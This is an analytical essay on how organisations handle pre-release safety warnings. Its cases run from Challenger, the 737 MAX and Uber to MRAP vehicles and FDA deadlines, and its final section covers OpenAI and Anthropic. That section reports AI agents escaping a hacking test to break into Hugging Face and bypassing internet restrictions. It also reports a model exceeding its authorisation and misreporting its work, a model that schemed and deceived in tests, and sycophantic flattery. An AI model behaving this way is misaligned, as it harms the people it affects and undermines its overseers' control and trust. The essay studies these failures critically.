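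Isaacman identified leadership, not a deadline, as the main failure. But managers had reasons to want the capsule in service. It was about seven years behind its original date for a crewed flight, and NASA wanted two companies able to carry astronauts so that it would not depend on one. We can infer that this made managers more willing to launch with a known leak and an incomplete understanding of the earlier thruster failures. The same pressure may have affected the argument over the return, but it did not decide the outcome.

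### The Boeing 737 MAX

Boeing developed the 737 MAX to compete with Airbus's more efficient A320neo. The MAX's larger engines changed how it handled, so Boeing added software called MCAS, which could push the nose down automatically. MCAS relied on one sensor at a time. On two flights, in October 2018 and March 2019, it responded to false readings by repeatedly pushing the nose down. Both planes crashed, killing 346 people in total.

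The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020) gives the most detailed account of the warnings inside Boeing. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond when the flight-control software MCAS activated wrongly in a simulator, and described the result as catastrophic. Boeing continued to assume that pilots would react within four seconds. In 2015 an engineer asked whether a single faulty sensor could trigger the software. It could, but Boeing kept the design. According to AirInsight's (2020) summary, the committee concluded that Boeing handled such concerns inadequately or dismissed them.

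Boeing had a financial reason to treat MCAS as a minor change. It had promised Southwest Airlines a discount of $1 million per aircraft if pilots needed simulator training to fly the MAX. Anyone who argued that MCAS was new and dangerous was also arguing for more training, which threatened one of the aircraft's main selling points.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft, delegated much of the checking to Boeing employees. The committee called this "conflicted representation". Among the employees who did this work and answered a 2016 internal survey, 39% said they had perceived possible undue pressure. Vaughan found a similar problem at NASA, where safety staff depended on the project they were supposed to check.

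After the first crash, the FAA had a numerical estimate of the risk, which Boisjoly had lacked. Its analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX could have about 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA still let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing changed the software. The decision had some justification, because most of those crashes would have come later, with thousands of aircraft in service, and Boeing expected to finish the repair within months. But the second crash came less than five months after the first, which suggests that the estimate was far too low.

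Another warning came from Ed Pierson, a senior manager at the factory in Renton, Washington. In June 2018 he emailed the head of the 737 programme and recommended stopping production until workers had caught up, but Boeing did not stop. *Statement of Edward F. Pierson* (Pierson, 2019), his testimony to Congress, describes the "alarming state" of the factory, where Boeing was raising output although staff were tired and parts were arriving late. Pierson was not warning about MCAS. Ethiopian investigators later suspected that an electrical fault from the factory had caused the false sensor readings in the second crash, but their American counterparts thought that a bird had probably hit the sensor. His email is therefore good evidence of production pressure, but it is uncertain whether that pressure contributed to the crashes.

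JURIST's *House committee finds failings at Boeing and FAA in 737 MAX probe* (2020) lists production pressure first among the committee's five themes. The others are faulty assumptions, concealment, conflicted representation and Boeing's influence over the FAA. Direct evidence of the production pressure includes the Southwest contract, Pierson's email and a countdown clock that Boeing's managers kept in a conference room. But the most damaging decisions about MCAS seem to have been driven more by the cost of training than by a release date.

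Staff of the committee's Democratic majority wrote the report after reviewing hundreds of thousands of pages. Like most inquiries after disasters, it did not compare the MAX with a successful aircraft. Boeing could also say that the FAA had found the MAX compliant with its rules. The committee replied that two crashes of a compliant aircraft showed that the rules were inadequate.

### Uber's self-driving cars, 2018

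On 13 March 2018, Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving car unit, sent an 890-word email to the unit's head, other executives and lawyers. *Fatal Uber Self-Driving Car Accident Could Have Been Prevented, Says Former Manager* (Corbett, 2018) describes it as a warning about safety. Miller wrote that "a car was damaged nearly every other day in February", as quoted in SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018). He also complained that Uber had not properly investigated near misses, according to Computing's *Uber manager raised concerns about self-driving vehicle programme*.

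Uber had recently reduced the staff in each test car from two people to one. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reports that Miller proposed putting the second person back. He did not ask Uber to abandon the tests. Five days after his email, one of the cars killed Elaine Herzberg, who was walking her bicycle across a road at night in Tempe, Arizona.

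The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates American transport accidents, found that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. The software kept reclassifying her as a vehicle, a bicycle or something else, and each time it discarded the record of her movement that it needed to predict her path. It was not designed to account for pedestrians outside a crossing. When it detected the emergency, it waited one second before acting, because Uber had added a delay to stop the car braking for false alarms. Engadget's *NTSB blames Uber's 'inadequate safety culture' for self-driving fatality* (2019) reports that Uber had also switched off the Volvo's own emergency braking.

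All of this left only the driver to prevent a crash, and she was watching a television programme on her phone. The NTSB named her inattention as the probable cause. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak supervision of its drivers and failure to guard against complacency as contributing factors, and attributed them all to an inadequate safety culture. The site Visual Expert criticises the verdict, calling it surprising that the board blamed the driver after accepting so much evidence against the company. The objection is reasonable, since people are bad at watching a machine that rarely needs intervention. But the two findings are compatible, because an attentive driver would probably have had time to stop, even though a careful company would not have relied on the driver staying attentive.

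Miller's proposal addressed the weakness that made the software's mistake fatal, although he did not predict the mistake itself. A driver would have found it harder to watch television with a colleague in the next seat. Uber would have paid more in wages and might have driven fewer test miles, but the programme could have continued.

The uninvestigated near misses are more serious evidence against Uber than the email, because they imply that its managers had been missing signs of danger for longer. The email is weaker evidence that executives ignored warnings, since five days is a short time for a large company to act and journalists obtained the email only because the crash had made it newsworthy.

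Uber was competing with Waymo, Google's sister company, and using one driver per car let it test more cars with the same staff. Schedule pressure could plausibly explain that choice, but this is an inference, because the NTSB's list of causes does not include deadlines or competition.

### Comparing the five cases

| Case | Who warned | What acting on the warning required | Evidence of schedule pressure |
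|---|---|---|---|
| Challenger | The contractor's engineers | Waiting for warmer weather | Shown for the programme, inferred for the launch decision |
| Columbia | NASA's engineers | Taking pictures of the wing | Shown for the programme, inferred for the refusal |
| Starliner | NASA's engineers | Using another spacecraft | Inferred for the launch, not decisive for the return |
| 737 MAX | A test pilot, an engineer and a factory manager | Changing the software, training pilots or pausing production | Shown for production, inferred for the software |
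| Uber | A manager of test operations | Putting a second person in each car | Inferred |

Except at Boeing, the people who gave warnings were asking for fairly little. This counts against the simplest version of the schedule-pressure explanation, in which managers accept a known danger because holding the system back would be too disruptive. More likely, the managers thought the danger was very small or worried about what agreeing would lead to. Mulloy, for example, feared a permanent rule, and an anomaly report on the foam could have delayed several flights.

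Schedule pressure can also reduce what people know before anyone gives a warning. NASA reviewed Challenger before it had examined the previous shuttle's boosters, and Uber left near misses uninvestigated. Investigators will miss this effect if they ask only whether someone felt rushed on the day.

Separating the customer from the manufacturer helped in 2024, when NASA, the customer, was cautious and Boeing, the manufacturer, was confident. It did not help in 1986, when the manufacturer dropped its caution after its customer objected. A second organisation therefore protects users only if either organisation can stop a release when it has doubts, even if the other is confident.

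There are several possible reasons why NASA did better in 2024 than in 1986 or 2003. Its managers may have learned from the two disasters, which Nelson's remarks suggest they had in mind. They also had months to decide, whereas Thiokol's engineers had one evening. And they had a spare spacecraft, so they could take the engineers' doubts seriously without leaving the astronauts stranded for good. To find out whether NASA's habits had changed, we would need to see how it responds to a similar doubt when it has no other way to bring a crew home.

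## Evidence on warnings that waiting does harm

The people who warned NASA, Boeing and Uber wanted them to slow down. The US Navy and the Marine Corps received well-documented requests for better equipment, and both let the requests lapse. Schedule pressure can't be the only reason organisations discount warnings, because a warning that waiting does harm gives them a reason to go faster. These two military cases have the same weakness as disaster inquiries, because historians and auditors seldom write about a warning against delay unless the new system turned out to be good. Drug approval provides better evidence, since researchers can count every approval.

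### William Sims and naval gunfire

In the 1890s, naval guns were hard to aim because ships rolled. The historian Elting Morison (1950) describes how a gunner usually set the barrel's elevation for the range, waited for the roll to bring his sights onto the target, and fired slightly early to allow for his reaction time. In 1899, five American ships each fired for five minutes at an old lightship 1,600 yards away and hit it twice in total.

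Percy Scott, a British captain, had found a better method the year before. In rough weather he noticed that his most accurate gunner was moving the barrel up and down to compensate for the roll. Scott changed the gears so that every gunner could do this easily, and mounted the telescopic sight so that it no longer recoiled into the gunner's eye. His crews could then use continuous-aim firing, keeping their guns on the target throughout the roll. Six years after the lightship test, one naval gunner made 15 hits in a minute at the same range. The difference is enormous, although one man's score is not a fair comparison with that of five ships.

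William Sims, a junior American officer, learned the method from Scott in China in 1900 and tried it on his own ship. Over two years he sent Washington 13 reports, with target scores, descriptions of the training and an explanation of how American equipment had to change. Morison divides the response into three stages:

1. Silence. Officials filed the reports and forgot them. Cockroaches ate parts of some.
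2. Rebuttal. Sims adopted a harsher tone and sent copies to other officers, so Washington had to answer. The head of the Bureau of Ordnance, which was responsible for the guns, replied that American equipment was as good as British equipment and that continuous-aim firing was impossible. In an experiment, five men had been unable to move a six-inch gun fast enough to follow a roll of five degrees in ten seconds.
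3. Name-calling. Officials called Sims an egotist and accused him of falsifying evidence.

The bureau had run its experiment on land, at the Washington Navy Yard. At sea, a heavy barrel tends to keep pointing the same way while the ship rolls beneath it, so the gunner needs much less force. Operational testing is meant to prevent this kind of mistake, which can make a good system look bad or a bad one look good. Several ships were already using the method when the bureau declared it impossible, so officials could have settled the question by watching one of them fire.

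Sims finally wrote to President Theodore Roosevelt, an extraordinary step for a lieutenant. Roosevelt brought him home in late 1902 and put him in charge of target practice, a post he held for six years.

Morison gives three reasons for the resistance. Officials honestly disbelieved the claims, some had designed the equipment Sims was criticising, and they wanted to preserve the Navy's way of life. He considers the last reason the most important, and points out that gunnery officers later gained power and promotions at others' expense. But he infers this motive from what happened afterwards, and the first two reasons may be enough to explain the resistance. The Navy had just won a war against Spain with the old gunnery method, although only 121 of its 9,500 shots had hit. Sims had also told Washington that its newest battleship was not a battleship at all, so officials may have taken him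 for a habitual complainer.

Morison was Sims's son-in-law, which may have made him harder on the officials. But he also criticises Sims for attacking them so fiercely that they could not give in without looking weak. Sims defended himself by saying that they had ignored his polite reports.

It was reasonable to ask Sims for proof. Someone who warns against delay is usually also promoting a new system, and its sponsor should have to show that it works. Sims had done so, but the bureau trusted its own experiment over his results.

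### Mine-resistant vehicles in Iraq

A century later, US Marines in Iraq were driving Humvees, light vehicles whose flat bottoms and low weight made them vulnerable to mines. Mine-resistant vehicles have a V-shaped armoured hull that deflects a blast from below. On 17 February 2005 a deputy commander of the Marines in Iraq signed an urgent request for 1,169 of them. The Department of Defense Inspector General's *Marine Corps Implementation of the Urgent Universal Needs Process* (2008) traces what happened to it:

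1. The office that buys the Marines' equipment had seen a draft and asked industry for information in December 2004. It identified nine possible suppliers.
2. In March 2005 mid-level officers proposed to a board of senior generals that the Marines use such vehicles on a large scale. The Marine Corps' second-in-command was in favour and ordered a study. The auditors found no evidence that anyone did it.
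3. A working group wrote a paper on the options. The latest of three drafts recommended buying a limited number immediately.
4. In June the Commandant, who heads the Marine Corps, decided to replace every Humvee in Iraq with a factory-armoured version. One general told his colleagues by email that this was the best protection available. Another replied that the Marines needed more than armoured Humvees.
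5. On 8 August the working group told the council that decides on such requests that a solution was on its way. Work on the request then stopped, and the council never received a proposal. An information technology specialist closed the file in November 2006.

The Commandant told the auditors that he had not meant to stop the request. Apparently nobody rejected it, and staff took his decision about Humvees to have settled the matter. The failure was hard to correct because the commanders in Iraq had no refusal to appeal against. They sent new requests in May and July 2006 through a system shared by all the armed forces, and these led to a full programme. In May 2007 the Defense Secretary made it the Pentagon's top purchasing priority, and by November 2008 more than 12,000 vehicles had gone to the war zones.

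Good arguments supported the armoured Humvee in 2005. It was already in production, so it was the fastest way to give the Marines more protection. Most bombs at the time hit vehicles from the side, and insurgents increased their use of mines under vehicles later, in the summer of 2006. The few mine-resistant vehicles already in Iraq were also unreliable. The general who signed the request for mine-resistant vehicles later said he had expected them within two to five years. The auditors disagreed, because his request gave the vehicles top priority and called the need immediate.

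The request was also one of many. Marines submitted 113 urgent requests between January 2005 and August 2006, according to Inside Defense, and by definition they claimed in each one that a unit's mission was in jeopardy or its risk of casualties was too high. Officials could not put every request first, but they could have made sure that each one got a decision. POGO's *Government Audit* reports that the Navy's auditors examined the process in 2007 and found it "not effective".

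Franz Gayl, a civilian science adviser to the Marine Corps, made the delay a public issue. In a case study completed in January 2008, he argued that the Marine Corps could have prevented hundreds of deaths and injuries by buying MRAP vehicles in 2005 instead of 2007, according to World Politics Review's *Marines to Pentagon*. The Marine Corps at first played down his study. It then asked the Inspector General to investigate because the allegations were so serious, *Inspector General to Investigate Allegations of MRAP Delays* (2008) reports.

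Defense Mirror's *DOD IG* reports that two watchdog groups urged Congress to investigate both the delay and retaliation against Gayl. In 2010 the Marine Corps suspended his security clearance and put him on leave, citing security violations. He returned to work the following year.

The Inspector General found no criminal negligence but confirmed Gayl's central complaint, that the Marine Corps had never properly dealt with the request. The auditors also found that the Pentagon had known before the war that mines were the main threat to such vehicles in this kind of conflict and that V-shaped hulls were available. Inside Defense reported that Neil Abercrombie, who chaired a House subcommittee on land forces, said "terrible misjudgments were made".

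The auditors did not estimate how many lives earlier delivery would have saved, but they reported that a Marine was four to five times less likely to be killed or injured in a mine-resistant vehicle than in an armoured Humvee. If that ratio applied to the Marines in question, the new vehicles would have prevented 75% to 80% of the casualties in the Humvees they replaced. World Politics Review reports that the delay may have raised casualties from roadside bombs by 50% or more. For a 50% increase, a little over 40% of these casualties must have occurred in vehicles that the new ones would have replaced.

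This is possible, because the request was for 1,169 vehicles and the Commandant's plan covered 1,809 Humvees. But it also assumes the vehicles would have arrived promptly. The Marines had received 27 similar vehicles about six months after approving the need for them, and a much larger order would have taken longer. The safety ratio may also be misleading if the two kinds of vehicle drove on different roads or faced different bombs. Gayl's estimate of hundreds of deaths and injuries is therefore plausible but unproven, and it does not separate deaths from injuries.

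### Visible and invisible victims

Critics of the FDA, the American medicines regulator, argue that it has a lasting bias towards delay. If it approves a harmful drug, doctors can identify the patients the drug injured, and journalists and Congress can ask who approved it. If it delays a good drug, patients die of the disease they already had. Usually nobody can tell which of them the drug would have saved, so nobody blames the reviewer.

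A delay can harm many people who are never recognised as its victims. The FDA took 33 months on average to review a drug in 1991 and 19 months in 2001. For a drug that prevents 1,000 deaths a year, approval 14 months sooner would prevent nearly 1,200 deaths. If releasing a faulty drug does as much harm as delaying a good one, officials should hold a drug back only when the chance that it is faulty is above 50%. An official who is blamed for all the harm from a faulty drug, but for only a tenth of the harm from delaying a good one, would hold a drug back when that chance is above about 9%.

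This argument is sound but incomplete, because the victims of a harmful drug can also be hard to identify. The painkiller Vioxx left the market in 2004 because it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Many people have heart attacks without taking any drug, so it is often impossible to tell whether Vioxx caused a particular one. Researchers have to compare large groups of patients to detect the harm.

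Some victims of delay are easy to see. People with a fatal disease know they are waiting and can organise and lobby, unlike the people a new drug will injure, who do not yet know who they are. Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, name organised patients and drug companies as the main intended beneficiaries of the 1992 law that put the FDA on a timetable.

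### Drugs approved just before a deadline

Under that law, drug companies pay the FDA fees in return for the deadlines. By 2008 the FDA had six months to review priority drugs and ten months for most others. It can miss the deadline for an individual drug, but Congress considers its record when renewing the fees. At the time, the fees paid for about half the cost of reviewing new drugs.

Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn published the first study of the effect on safety in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in March 2008. They compared drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline with all other new drugs, counting how many in each group the manufacturer later withdrew for safety reasons or had to label with a black box warning. KFF Health News gives the original figures in *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* and the figures after a correction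 that July in *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines*.

| | Approved in the two months before the deadline | All other drugs |
|---|---|---|
| **Original study (1993–2004)** | 14% of 97 drugs had serious safety problems | 3% of 216 drugs |
| **Corrected study (1993–2005)** | 15% of 88 drugs | 5% of 226 drugs |

The correction followed complaints from the FDA that it could not reproduce the results. Carpenter admitted missing four or five black box warnings, but said the FDA had missed many as well, and he put his data online. The FDA's own figures showed slightly more withdrawals among drugs approved just before the deadline, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance, as CTV News reported.

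Serious problems are rare, so small errors matter. The corrected percentages correspond to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. The gap between the two rates is unlikely to be due to chance, though the true difference could be from about 2 to 18 percentage points. But if just four of the 13 drugs belonged in the other group, the rates would be about 11% and 7%, and chance could easily explain the gap.

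The two sides disagreed about far more than four drugs. An FDA official said the agency approved the vast majority of new drugs at or just before the deadline, according to Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed*. In Carpenter's original data, the agency approved 31% in the last two months. A few clerical errors could not produce such a difference, so the two sides probably defined the deadline differently or counted different drugs.

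Even with perfect data, the comparison would not prove that haste caused the problems. Reviewers may approve straightforward drugs early and argue about difficult ones until the deadline, in which case the approvals just before the deadline would include more risky drugs however carefully the reviewers worked. The researchers looked for this and found no sign of it, but they could check only recorded risks. Carpenter himself said that nobody could point to a single drug and claim that another two months would have made the difference. Janet Woodcock, who directed drug evaluation at the FDA, said that the agency would not approve a drug before it was ready to.

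The 2012 study by Carpenter and colleagues used more data and more measures of safety, including alerts that the FDA issued after approval. It also compared approvals with those from before 1992, when the FDA had no deadlines. If reviewers naturally finished many drugs after a certain number of months, approvals would have bunched at that point before the law too. The study found that the deadlines caused the bunching, and that drugs approved just before them again had more safety problems. Records of the FDA's advisory committees suggested that this may be because reviewers had too little time at the end to discuss a drug's label and plan how to manage its risks.

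Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli responded in *Time Enough for Safety*, arguing that the 2012 data still contained clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious differences between the drugs. After correcting for both, they found no reliable link between time pressure and safety. Nardinelli was an FDA economist who had also disputed the 2008 study, so he had a reason to defend the agency. Carpenter also had a reason to defend his earlier result.

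*Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) avoids the argument about FDA deadlines by studying the dates on which regulators approved drugs. Across the United States, the European Union, Japan, China and South Korea, 18.6% of approvals came in December, compared with the roughly 8% expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also surged at the end of each month and before national holidays. Drugs approved in these surges had more reports of hospitalisations, life-threatening incidents and deaths, especially the drugs that regulators had rushed most.

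This result is harder to explain by saying that difficult drugs take longer to review, since there is no obvious reason why drugs whose reviews end in December should be more dangerous. Reviewers could still be clearing a backlog of difficult cases before the holidays. Cohen and colleagues found no formal quotas or bonuses that would account for the surges. They think regulators are trying to meet their own informal targets, so removing legal deadlines might not end the rush.

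The evidence that deadlines affect when regulators decide is therefore very good, and the FDA's objection that most approvals come at or just before the deadline supports it. There is reasonably good evidence that last-minute approvals are less safe, but the size of the effect is uncertain.

Even if the effect is real, the benefits of faster decisions could outweigh the harm, as the researchers acknowledge. In the corrected data, the extra risk amounts to about nine additional drugs with serious safety problems over 13 years. Against this, patients got more than 300 new drugs, many of them sooner than they would have before 1992. But the fees also paid for more staff, so the deadlines were not the only reason reviews got faster. Carpenter suggested that Congress should rely less on deadlines and more on hiring reviewers, which could shorten reviews without a rush at the end.

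### Why blame leads to haste in one place and delay in another

Hood's theory of blame can predict either haste or delay, depending on which mistake an official's superiors would notice first and trace back to that official.

| Organisation | Mistake that staff would expect to answer for | Direction of the incentive |
|---|---|---|
| A weapons programme office | Missing a date or losing the budget | Release too early |
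| The Navy's Bureau of Ordnance, 1900–1902 | Having designed poor equipment | Delay |
| The Marine Corps' development staff, 2005 | Competing with the Commandant's chosen vehicle | Delay |
| The FDA before 1992 | Approving a drug that injures people | Delay |
| The FDA just before a deadline | Missing the deadline | Release too early |

The military knew the names of the Marines killed in Humvees and how they died, but it was natural to blame the insurgents who planted the bombs rather than an office in Virginia that had let a request lapse. Gayl's study connected the deaths to that office. A warning about delay may therefore carry more weight if it identifies both the people whom waiting will harm and the official responsible for the delay.

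Such a table is easy to fill in after the event. The development staff's motive is particularly uncertain, because they may have thought the Commandant had chosen the right vehicle. The FDA provides a fairer test, because Congress changed the penalties while the agency's main task stayed the same. Carpenter and colleagues point out that missing a deadline has certain and immediate consequences, while damage to the agency's reputation from a bad decision is uncertain and may take years. Approvals bunch just before the deadline, as the theory predicts.

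The FDA's slowness before 1992 is weaker evidence for the theory. Reviewers may have feared blame for a harmful drug, but there may also have been too few of them. The 1992 law added both money and deadlines, so the faster reviews that followed don't show how much of the earlier delay came from fear.

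## What AI companies did when warned about a release

Carpenter could study every new drug the FDA approved, but nobody keeps a list of AI releases and the warnings that came before them. The public record consists of a few cases, nearly all at the American companies OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, and Anthropic.

| Case | Warning | Response | Outcome | Main source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Safety staff had about a week for their tests | OpenAI kept the launch date | Staff reportedly found later that the model exceeded an internal standard | Unnamed staff |
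| GPT-4o update, April 2025 | Expert testers felt that something was slightly off | OpenAI released the update | OpenAI withdrew it within days | The company |
| Tests of new OpenAI models, 2026 | Two employees said the company was monitoring the models poorly | Executives ignored them | Months later, OpenAI's agents broke into another company | Leaked emails |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4, 2025 | Outside testers advised against any release | Anthropic corrected the model | Anthropic released the corrected version | The company |
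| GPT-6.1 Astra, September 2026 | The model overstepped its instructions in tests | OpenAI shelved it | OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November | The company |
| New Anthropic models, autumn 2026 | Safeguards against misuse fell short of the company's standard | Anthropic paused general release and, separately, postponed a training run | Training will start in January at the earliest | The company |
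| Unreleased models at both companies, November 2026 | Staff doubted that anyone could release them safely | Both companies said they might slow down | Unresolved | Unnamed staff |

The companies announced the holds themselves, while most of the overridden warnings became public through leaks. Companies have a reason to publicise holds that make them look careful, and leaks, like disaster inquiries, seldom reveal false alarms. The number of cases on each side of the table is therefore weak evidence of how often AI companies heed warnings.

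### Releases that went ahead

OpenAI released GPT-4o in ChatGPT in May 2024. Verma, Tiku and Zakrzewski (2024), in the Washington Post's *OpenAI promised to make its AI safe*, reported that some of the safety team felt pressured to rush a new set of tests for catastrophic risks because the company's leaders had already set the launch date. Their sources were three unnamed people, one of whom complained that OpenAI had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. A member of the team responsible for the tests confirmed that staff had squeezed them into one week, and said the company was rethinking its approach. OpenAI replied that it had not cut corners, but acknowledged that the launch had been stressful.

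The Wall Street Journal later reported that the testers had nine days, and that executives wanted to launch before Google's annual developer conference. According to its unnamed sources, an analysis after the launch found that GPT-4o exceeded OpenAI's internal standard for persuasion, the ability to change people's beliefs. But OpenAI's safety report that August rated the model's overall risk as "medium", low enough for release under the company's rules. Both newspapers describe people who wanted more time, but neither describes anyone who had found a dangerous fault. The case is therefore good evidence that OpenAI knew less about the model because of a deadline, but weak evidence that the model was unfit to release.

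In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o in a way that made it sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users and agreed with them too readily. It began to withdraw the update three days after finishing the release. The company's own account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), explains how the fault got through:

1. The standard tests gave good results, but none of them measured sycophancy.
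2. In a trial with a small share of users, people seemed to like the new version.
3. Some of the expert testers, who try out each model by talking to it, said that its behaviour felt slightly off.
4. OpenAI had to choose between the figures and the testers' impressions, and it went with the figures.

OpenAI has since called this the wrong decision. The user trial was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI had trained the update partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. If that training taught the model to flatter people, it should also do well in a trial that measures whether people like it.

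In an invented example, 10% of updates have a fault of this kind, and faulty and sound updates do equally well with users. A good result with users then leaves the chance of a fault at 10%. If testers feel uneasy about 60% of faulty updates and 20% of sound ones, their unease raises the chance to 25%. A vague impression can therefore be more informative about a fault than a precise measurement of how users respond.

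A 25% chance of a fault would not always justify cancelling an update that the company can reverse in about a day. But OpenAI could also have tested further, as Pauker and Kassirer recommend when the probability is in the middle range. Taking a few days to write a test for flattery would have had little downside, since users already had a working version of GPT-4o. OpenAI later promised to block launches when testers' impressions are bad, even if the figures look good.

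The most serious of the overridden warnings came from two OpenAI employees. They emailed top executives to say that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests of their abilities, according to *OpenAI ignored employees who warned it wasn't doing enough about security*, a New York Times article by Frenkel, Volz and Freedman. The reporters saw the emails and wrote that the executives ignored them. The Straits Times republished the article with a summary labelled "AI generated", which gives release deadlines as the reason for the executives' decision. The evidence for that explanation is weaker than the evidence for the emails. The summary also includes OpenAI's reply that it is committed to safety and acts promptly on the problems people report.

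In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its agents, AI models that carry out tasks on their own, could hack. Hundreds of them got out of the test and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts other developers' AI models. OpenAI's technical report on the incident dates the attack to 11–13 July. Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July, and OpenAI found on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. If OpenAI had been watching its tests closely, it should have known about the attack before Hugging Face did.

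The delay suggests that the two employees were right about the monitoring. But they don't appear to have predicted the attack, and better monitoring might have shortened it without preventing it. The emails probably look more pointed in hindsight than they did at the time. Even so, OpenAI had less excuse than Uber, whose executives received Robbie Miller's email only five days before the fatal crash.

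The attack also happened before any release, and Hugging Face was not using the models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) lists the attack among several incidents caused by unreleased models. Postponing the launch would not have protected Hugging Face unless OpenAI had also postponed or changed the test.

### Releases that companies held back

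In 2025 Anthropic gave an early version of Claude Opus 4 to Apollo Research, a British organisation that tests whether AI models deceive people. Apollo found that the model often schemed and deceived when this would help it reach a goal, so Apollo advised Anthropic not to release that version to the public or to its own staff. Anthropic published this advice in the model's system card, the safety report that AI companies release with a new model.

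Anthropic replied that its own staff had seen similar behaviour in the early version, which was too willing to follow harmful instructions, and that further training had largely fixed this. Apollo had also placed the model in extreme situations, and acknowledged that many of the model's attempts at deception would probably have failed in practice. Anthropic released the corrected model in May 2025.

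Anthropic's response to Apollo is the clearest case of an AI company changing a model after explicit advice against releasing it. But the advice was easy to follow, because it concerned an unfinished version that Anthropic was still training. It would have been harder to follow if it had concerned the final version in the week of the launch. It is also unclear how much difference Apollo made, because Anthropic had noticed the problem too.

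OpenAI paused work on its models several times after the Hugging Face attack. In August 2026 it announced a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for models it was preparing to release. Its largest planned training run stayed on hold until 28 August, according to the company's *Path to Astra* (2026). In September it announced a broader pause that covered training, testing and other work in which its most capable models use tools. The Press Trust of India attributed this pause to an agent that had bypassed a restriction on internet access during training, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) describes the pause as brief and reports that OpenAI resumed training after cutting off the models' internet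 access.

In late September OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, an update to its most advanced model that it had planned to release in October. The company said publicly that the model was not as good as it wanted at "staying within scope and authorization", or at telling users what work it had done. These faults are serious in an agent that can act on someone's computer, because users cannot stop an action they have neither authorised nor been told about.

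The warning seems to have come from OpenAI's own tests, and no employee or outside adviser is known to have objected. This differs from a case in which a worried engineer persuades a manager. Nobody would have needed to persuade the people running the release if they also ran the tests and accepted the results.

OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, about seven weeks after shelving its predecessor. Its announcement, *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, presents Astra as a model for the hardest professional projects. The delay had not made the model less dangerous if misused. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Places GPT-6.2 Astra in High AI Self-Improvement Tier* (2026) reports that OpenAI rates it "Critical" for cybersecurity, the top level on its scale, and "High" for biological and chemical capabilities and for AI self-improvement.

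GPT-6.1's faults were in its behaviour, so the ratings do not show whether OpenAI fixed them. The best evidence would be a comparison of how often GPT-6.1 and GPT-6.2 exceed their authorisation in the same tests. Bloomberg's report instead cites OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 beat Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on professional work at a fraction of the cost. The seven-week hold was worthwhile if GPT-6.2 keeps to its instructions, but otherwise it only postponed the problem.

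### Anthropic's three delays

On 30 November 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay that announced or described three different delays. Some reports merged them. For example, *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026) presents the six weeks as a delay to the model's release, although it quotes passages in which Amodei distinguishes the three delays.

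- **General release.** Anthropic had recently paused the general release of new frontier models because its misuse classifiers, programs that detect and block dangerous requests, were not yet good enough for more capable models.
- **Internal use.** It had limited its own staff's use of one frontier model while it continued testing and strengthened its monitoring and controls.
- **Training.** It had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Pretraining is the first and usually the longest stage, in which a model learns from a huge collection of text and other data.

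The six-week delay applies only to the training run. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, reported on 3 December that models already on sale were unaffected. Amodei said he would extend the delay if he was not satisfied with progress by January.

Anthropic used the pause to move staff. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reports that dozens of technical employees had already switched from building models to working on security, monitoring and alignment (making a model's behaviour match human intentions and values). More than 100 others were following, including several senior leaders. According to UNN's *Anthropic took a "pause" and postponed training a new AI model*, the company also said it had fixed more than 18,000 vulnerabilities in its internal systems. That count is hard to interpret without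 knowing how serious the vulnerabilities were, but moving people away from the next model is a real sacrifice.

Amodei said that no incident had prompted the training delay and that Anthropic wanted "to hold ourselves to a higher standard of safety" (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). If so, the company acted before anything went wrong, as people who warn that a system isn't ready usually ask. Amodei did not name anyone whose warning had changed his mind.

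*Same Song, New Ticker*, a post on the blog Tech Trenches, objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training start, so the company is the only source for both. It also points out that Anthropic had already disclosed the delay on 26 October, among the risks to investors in the prospectus for its stock market listing. The post accepts that something in the schedule did change, because a false statement in a prospectus can have legal consequences.

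Anthropic also kept releasing products. It released updated versions of its most advanced models, Fable and Mythos, on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches, and Scripps News mentions recent updates to both. This is compatible with a pause on newer and more capable models, but it means that customers would have noticed little and that outsiders cannot easily tell which models the pause has held back.

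### The staff warnings of November 2026

Six days before Amodei's essay, the news site Axios published warnings from inside OpenAI and Anthropic. Mills spoke to more than two dozen unnamed people familiar with the internal debates. They told her that both companies had unreleased models far more powerful than anything on sale, and that many employees no longer believed the companies could release them safely. Some thought the problem was fixable, while others wanted the companies to stop training new models altogether. Several feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

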